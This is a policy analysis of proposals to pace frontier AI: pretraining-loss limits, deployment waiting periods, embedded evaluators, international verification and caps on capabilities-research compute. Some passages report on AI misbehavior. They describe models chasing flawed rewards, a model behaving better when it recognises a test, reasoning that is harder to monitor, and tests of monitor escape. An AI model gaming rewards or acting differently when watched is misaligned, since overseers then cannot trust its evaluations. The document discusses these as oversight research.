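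A loss limit would avoid the main weakness of a compute threshold. A developer who finds a better pretraining method reaches the permitted loss with less compute, but still has to stop there. Nobody would have to guess how fast algorithms will improve or lower a compute threshold every year. Developers can also measure loss during pretraining, before they begin reinforcement learning.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarizes four difficulties that Pachocki named. Losses are hard to compare between companies, a given loss doesn't correspond to any particular danger, progress outside pretraining doesn't count, and nobody knows how low loss can go.

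Loss per token is hard to compare across models partly because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.9, for a total of 225. Another splits it into 200 longer tokens with an average loss of 1.0, for a total of 200. The second model predicted the passage better, but its loss per token is higher. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) relays a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in how its own models split text. It also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

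### Why loss fell faster in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

More compute alone would normally produce the opposite pattern. A standard scaling law has the form

L(C) = E + a × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, a and α are constants, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the rest of the loss by the same percentage, so the drop gets smaller each time. If compute grows at a steady rate, the curve flattens.

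Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Under the same equation, if effective compute had been growing by a factor of g each year, it would have to grow by a factor of at least g^7 for loss to fall seven times as fast. A developer whose effective compute had been doubling every year would need at least a 128-fold increase.

That is easier to believe if OpenAI's earlier progress was unusually slow, as gw (2026) proposes in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model from about March 2026 then combined two years of research. The data fit this account, since OpenAI's pretraining loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

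*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心, lists the Anthropic losses that Kaplan published on December 4. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November an unreleased model had reached 0.225, a rate of about 0.043 a year. Anthropic used different test data, so its losses can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, but its rate of improvement roughly doubled. Catching up therefore probably explains much of OpenAI's sevenfold jump, but not all of the industry's acceleration.

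Both companies also had unreleased models with lower losses than their public ones. OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If negotiators had set a limit at the level of the best public model, both companies would already have crossed it.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. The table uses the figures relayed by 机器之心, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

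| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3. The mismatch between loss and capability persists in newer models. An internal Anthropic model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 versus 0.243) but a slightly lower capability score (175.8 versus 177.4).

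Larsen and colleagues accept that a loss limit would be incomplete. They think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into an AI that can do all of AI research. That AI could then probably build smarter systems without crossing the limit. If they are right, a loss limit would have to come with other restrictions from the start.

Kaplan also objects that companies could make their loss look worse than it should. They could change how quickly learning slows at the end of a run, add a second training goal, or format their training text differently from the test text. None of these changes has to weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss, so a company would lose almost nothing. But to get a worse score on a broad set of capability tests, it would have to sell a worse model or lie.

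Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss on any text containing that letter but could still be extremely capable. They would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little more to bring out hidden abilities. They expect auditors to catch blatant cheating but admit some cases would be unclear, such as a company switching to a training goal other than predicting the next token.

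The third objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI more dangerous, because companies would do more reinforcement learning on smaller pretrained models. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments. If the reward in one is flawed, heavy training can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing the task properly. Kaplan also published misbehavior scores, where lower is better, from automated tests of four models that went through post-training together. The scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

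This is weak support for the objection. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognize that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it was being watched, as Kaplan acknowledged. The comparison also leaves out the case Kaplan worries about, a small model with unusually heavy reinforcement learning. OpenAI has the opposite concern. Its research found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that AI monitors will improve with pretraining too.

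### What Anthropic would measure instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three kinds of measurement: a broad capability index after training, tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far humans remain involved. Evaluators inside the companies would also apply these to unreleased models. These measurements cover far more of what matters than loss does, but companies would still have to agree on which result would require them to stop.

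Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold of this kind, but it is hard to apply. According to Cotra, Anthropic crosses it when capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to AI research, and the speedup plausibly comes from AI. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's estimate of the speedup can't settle the question because its confidence interval includes values both below and above twofold. Two governments that disagreed like this would have no neutral way to decide who was right.

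Any limit on capability also lets unused algorithms accumulate. If pretraining methods improved sixfold during a year-long limit on loss, a company that then broke the limit could get as much from a training run as it would have from six times the compute a year earlier. Spies or departing employees could also pass the methods to others. Larsen and colleagues still favor a loss limit, because the benefit of the delay may outweigh the harm of faster progress afterward, but they would also restrict research on pretraining.

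### Judging a model before it exists

Barnett objects to waiting for dangerous models to appear because nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it. That objection applies to every capability limit. One reply is that developers can forecast by training a series of small models, fitting a scaling law to their losses and extrapolating to a larger model. But this method only predicts loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, pointed out in a comment on OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

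Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to predict abilities more directly in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They compared six methods. Some predict an agent's benchmark score straight from compute or release date, while others first predict a general measure, such as a rating based on human judgments, and use it to predict the score. The researchers checked the methods by backtesting, or using older data to predict results already known.

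Such forecasts assume that past relationships, such as the one between loss and score, will continue. A straight line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in the table above predicts a score of about 128 points for a model with o3's loss, 21 points below what o3 scored. An error that large would be serious in a treaty, because governments would have approved the training run based on the forecast.

A second reply is to check models repeatedly instead of once. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's proposal that companies assess risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or start using one internally. The government could block either step if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could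 lengthen the wait.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how a wait could work. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. They would send an auditor a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights. For a fixed number of days after that, they could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. Training could continue in the meantime, because blocking it would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints.

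The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will adopt a 14-day wait and may lengthen it. The company also postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modeled how much each step would delay two milestones.

| Measure | Delay until AI does all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
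|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of wide ranges, and they assume the wait applies throughout the period. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue during those weeks. Lifland therefore wants longer waits and prefers limits on the compute that companies spend on AI research. The model's exact figures deserve little confidence, but its ranking makes sense, because a wait slows every round in which AI helps build better AI, while a postponed training run can benefit from whatever researchers discover in the meantime.

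### Evaluators inside the companies

Staged checks need evaluators who are independent of the developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made independent evaluation the first of three steps. Outside evaluators such as METR would get the kind of access employees have, and would examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The third is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent possible.

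Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving outside evaluators early access to models. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company may have used it internally for months. Apollo Research argues that such a test could not have caught the problem behind OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier. A final test also can't show whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs the model.

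Apollo Research is preparing to do this work itself, so it has a stake in the idea. But it also warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Another problem is that Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, so other companies and governments have to take much of it on trust.

### Whether governments could check each other's labs

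Of all these measures, loss would be the easiest for one country to check in another. Inspectors could bring text written after the model finished training, run the pretrained model on it inside the lab, and leave with a single number, without needing a copy of the weights. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the frontier companies. A test set for a treaty would need to include both English and Chinese, since a model trained mostly on one may predict the other less well.

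Checking for manipulation would be much harder, because inspectors would have to read the training code and data. Those contain the methods that American companies most want to keep from Chinese ones. A Chinese evaluator with the access of an Anthropic employee could learn enough to help Chinese developers catch up, and Beijing would have the same worry about American evaluators at DeepSeek. The governments might agree on evaluators from a third country, but both sides would still have to trust them with their most valuable commercial secrets.

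Inspectors would also have to be sure that they had seen every model. A hash proves that a lab hasn't changed the checkpoint it submitted, but the lab could have trained another one and said nothing. Warhead counts under SALT II could be based on missile tests because those were visible from outside, whereas an AI company can test a new model with no outward sign. The best way to rule out a hidden frontier model would be to know where all the large clusters were and what ran on them. A treaty that limited capability would therefore still need most of the system for tracking chips.

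### The diplomatic position in December 2026

The United States and China are not close to an agreement of this kind. China's foreign ministry and President Trump both rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Later that month, though, Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, praised the White House for taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could help after an accident, but it would not give either side the right to inspect the other's models.

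The White House has gone further with the companies. Altman wrote that AI labs had agreed, under the administration's Accord on Super Intelligence, to set standards and best practices for safety. According to Amodei, the accord also advocates steps similar to embedding evaluators across the industry. If American companies got used to outside evaluators, the government would at least know which kinds of access worked before negotiating with China.

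Amodei wants to pursue coordination with China while keeping export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei also backs three bills, including AI Overwatch and Chip Security, and thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

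The size of the American lead favors Lifland on one point. Amodei hopes that slowing down will gain a year or two for safety research, but the best Chinese models were probably only about five months behind in the summer. Chinese progress would slow somewhat if American companies stopped producing better models to learn from, but the United States would still struggle to gain two years without China's agreement or much stricter export controls.

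Britain has offered another forum for talks. On November 30, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". Its aims are human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. None of these is a numerical limit on chips or models, which may make the compact easier for the United States and China to accept. Of the four aims, independent checks would matter most for any later limit on capability, provided they gave foreign evaluators access to the labs.

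## Capping the share of compute spent on AI research

A limit on chips leaves companies free to choose how to use them, and a limit on models is hard to apply before a model exists. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting how companies use the chips they have. Each AI company would disclose how it uses its compute, an outside auditor would check the disclosure, and only a capped share could go to making AI more capable. The company could keep buying chips and use the rest of its compute to serve customers, run safeguards and do safety research.

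### What companies would disclose

A company would log every job run on its chips. Each record would include who started the job, the type of chip and the chip-hours used. Depending on the job, it would also include the model, the code and data, and whether the results feed into training. If an AI agent started the job, the record would link to that agent. The company would then convert the chip-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs by purpose.

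*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a fuller version of the proposal on its own website, suggests that companies publish a disclosure every two weeks. Each disclosure would include an estimate of its error and describe about 30 projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute, from the research that the company says doesn't improve capabilities. Companies could start by adding the disclosures to the safety plans that California's SB 53 requires, and later put them in financial reports, where false statements carry real liability. Dean and Larsen think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

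### An example split and Anthropic's figures

Larsen and Dean illustrate the cap with an example company.

| Use of compute | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Research to improve capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The cap lowers the capabilities total from 66% to 20%. The small difference from the first row is probably customer use that the company also trains on. Customers would get 2.7 times as much compute, so the company could sell most of the compute it took away from research. That would make the cap much cheaper for the company than a freeze on chips.

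The example fits what Anthropic has published fairly well. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three things to track and gave a snapshot from inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6% of research compute in one week of July, and AI-driven research about 12%. In the example, other research also uses about 6% of research compute before the cap (4 out of 68), and its share would rise to 37% afterward.

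Anthropic's spending roughly indicates how it splits compute between research and serving customers. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference, a research share of about 60%. The example's 66% is plausible for Anthropic, though the true figure could be somewhat lower.

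Safety research could also take its extra compute from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking compute from customers with taking it from capabilities research. If the risk of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts it to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research did at most one percentage point better, which suggests that the cap adds little. But the model sets a deadline for every new capability, which limits how much any rule can gain from delay. Larsen and Dean want a long delay, mainly to give governments time to act.

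### Where the year's delay comes from

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping AI research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use the term for a period in which AI systems quickly build better AI systems, which then do the same. The 15% cap is stricter than the one in their example.

Greenblatt's equation, in which software progress depends on labor and experiment compute, gives a rough check. A cut from 66% to 15% leaves a company with 4.4 times less compute for capabilities research. If its researchers' labor stays the same, progress slows by a factor of

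(66 / 15)^0.45 ≈ 1.9

Work that would have taken a year then takes about 23 months. The delay is 11 months if the explosion would otherwise have come at the end of 2027, which is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap, 66% before, one year of work left | 1.9-fold | 11 months |
| Cap of 20% | 1.7-fold | 9 months |
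| Research used only 50% before the cap | 1.7-fold | 9 months |
| Six months of work left | 1.9-fold | 6 months |
| AI does all the research and loses compute in proportion | 4.4-fold | 41 months |

The time left when the cap starts matters more than the exact cap or the starting share, because a late cap has less research to slow down. Mowshowitz wrote in November that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full AI self-improvement less than a year away. If that is right, the cap would have to start almost at once to gain a year.

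The biggest uncertainty is how much the cap would slow research done by AI agents. Larsen and Dean would count the compute that runs agents on capabilities research, so the agents would compete with experiments for the same 15%. At the moment, the agents could probably all keep working. If AI-driven research takes 12% of research compute, as at Anthropic, it would take about 8% of all compute at the example company. That would leave only 7% for everything else the cap covers, and this share would shrink as AI took over more of the research.

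How much AI progress depends on compute rather than labor is also uncertain. Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress, and understands the AI Futures Project's timelines model to imply about eight times. A cap on compute delays progress longer if extra labor achieves less.

A percentage cap also lets research compute grow as the company's total compute grows. You found that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, capabilities research under a 15% cap would regain its old amount of compute in about 13 months at Anthropic and 16 at OpenAI. Fifteen percent of Anthropic's current compute spending is about $6 billion a year, more than the company spent on all research and training compute in 2025. That would pay for some 40 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at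 the rent assumed earlier. Unless a treaty also limited the number of chips, the cap would therefore only delay the growth of research compute by a little over a year.

Even so, a year is much longer than the delay from making companies wait before using new models internally. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI takeoff and finds that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months. Research continues during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine the two measures, because the cap slows research immediately and the wait helps more in the long term. They tentatively rate the cap as equally good or slightly better, though they belong to the team that proposed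 it.

### What counts as capabilities research

Larsen and Dean count any work that makes AI more capable as AI research, even if it also makes AI safer. The clear cases are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running AI agents to help with any of these. They admit they can't define the category precisely, but they think the exact line doesn't matter much as long as the work outside it can't improve capabilities by a lot.

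Customer use is hard to classify because one computation can serve two purposes. If a customer pays a coding agent to fix a program and the company later trains its next model on the session, the same chip-hours served the customer and produced training data. Larsen and Dean would count any session a company trains on toward capabilities, even if the company paraphrases it first. But chip-hours are a poor measure of a session's value for training. A few good solutions to hard problems may improve a model more than a million routine chats, and under the cap companies would have far more customer sessions to choose from. A company might also decide to train on a session months after reporting the compute as customer service.

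Some safety research also makes models more useful, so it would count toward the cap. Counting it makes the cap harder to weaken, but gives companies a reason to drop some safety work they would otherwise want to do.

An earlier proposal from the same group avoids much of this sorting. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research, which would leave at most 5% for everything else. Auditors wouldn't have to judge whether the safety work improved capabilities. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that work, so they would gain little advantage from using it to improve capabilities. Publication would also give any useful discovery to developers in countries without a cap.

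### Slower discovery, but no recall

The cap would slow the search for better algorithms without banning anyone from studying or publishing them. If the compute needed for a given capability normally falls sixfold a year, it would fall about 2.5-fold a year at the speed of progress in the first row of the table. The compute needed would then halve every nine months instead of every four and a half, so a compute threshold would last about twice as long before it needed lowering.

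The cap would do least to slow ideas that need little hardware, and about half of the improvements in Barnett's catalog need little. Researchers could test many such ideas with a small part of the 15% of compute allowed for research.

A cap on the leading companies would leave a lot of compute uncapped. Epoch AI estimates that the top developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Other developers could keep looking for better methods and use any that the leading companies had already published or leaked. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead in AI illusory if China can copy algorithms or steal weights overnight. Parrack thinks slower development would give American companies time to improve their security, which would help contain future discoveries but not those already in circulation.

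Some customers would spend their extra compute on longer reasoning or more agents, which makes existing models more capable in use. A treaty meant to prevent dangerous uses of those models would need rules beyond the research cap.

### Making the cap international

Larsen and Dean think a year's delay most likely wouldn't prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use the time to set up a more durable system. One candidate is MIRI's "Plan S", an international agreement. The other is the AI Futures Project's own *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which countries would jointly control when developers build AI above a given level of capability, as part of a broader set of policies.

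In Plan A, countries coordinate before any of them regulates seriously at home. By August, Lifland and colleagues thought it might be better to start with American rules and extend them abroad. They argued that the US government could already, with little preparation, require companies to slow down, and that most of their domestic measures, including capping the share of compute spent on AI research, were also promising for an international agreement.

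*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether each state can tell if the others comply. An advisory brief from the United Nations (2025) lists both the amount and the allocation of compute among the things that states can verify now or soon. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic made a similar argument for tracking allocation, calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But satellites can help measure only the amount, so inspectors need records from inside the data center to check allocation.

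A foreign inspector would first need to know how many chips a company has, including rented ones, because a percentage is meaningless without the total. The inspector would then need evidence that jobs declared as customer service, safeguards or safety research are declared correctly, and that chips declared idle are idle. Capabilities research could stay mostly closed to the inspector, because all of its compute already counts toward the cap. The inspector would need to know how much compute the research uses, but not its methods. This is an important advantage over a limit on pretraining loss, which would require inspectors to read training code.

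The open part would still contain secrets. Customer records include private conversations, and safety researchers often study unreleased models. METR's arrangement with Anthropic let it disclose whether its findings depended on anything the company redacted. Treaty inspectors could similarly publish only a percentage and say whether it depended on withheld evidence. But they would have to see that evidence, and Anthropic would probably be more reluctant to show it to a Chinese inspector than to METR.

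The two countries would also have to agree on whether to equalize the percentage or the amount of compute spent on research. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, so if both accepted a 15% cap, the United States could still use nine times as much for research. Equal amounts would require different percentages, for example 5% in the United States and 45% in China. Parrack also estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival. Even if China had no cap, an American company limited to 15% of its compute could still do about as much research as a Chinese rival that used half of its own.

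A cap on use can start quickly because nobody has to build or dismantle anything, but a government can abandon it just as quickly. If a country left the agreement, its companies could switch chips from customers back to research within days. At the example company, capabilities research would jump from 20% of compute to 66%, and the stock of chips would have kept growing under the cap. Other countries would have much less warning than if the country had to build a chip plant first, which takes years.
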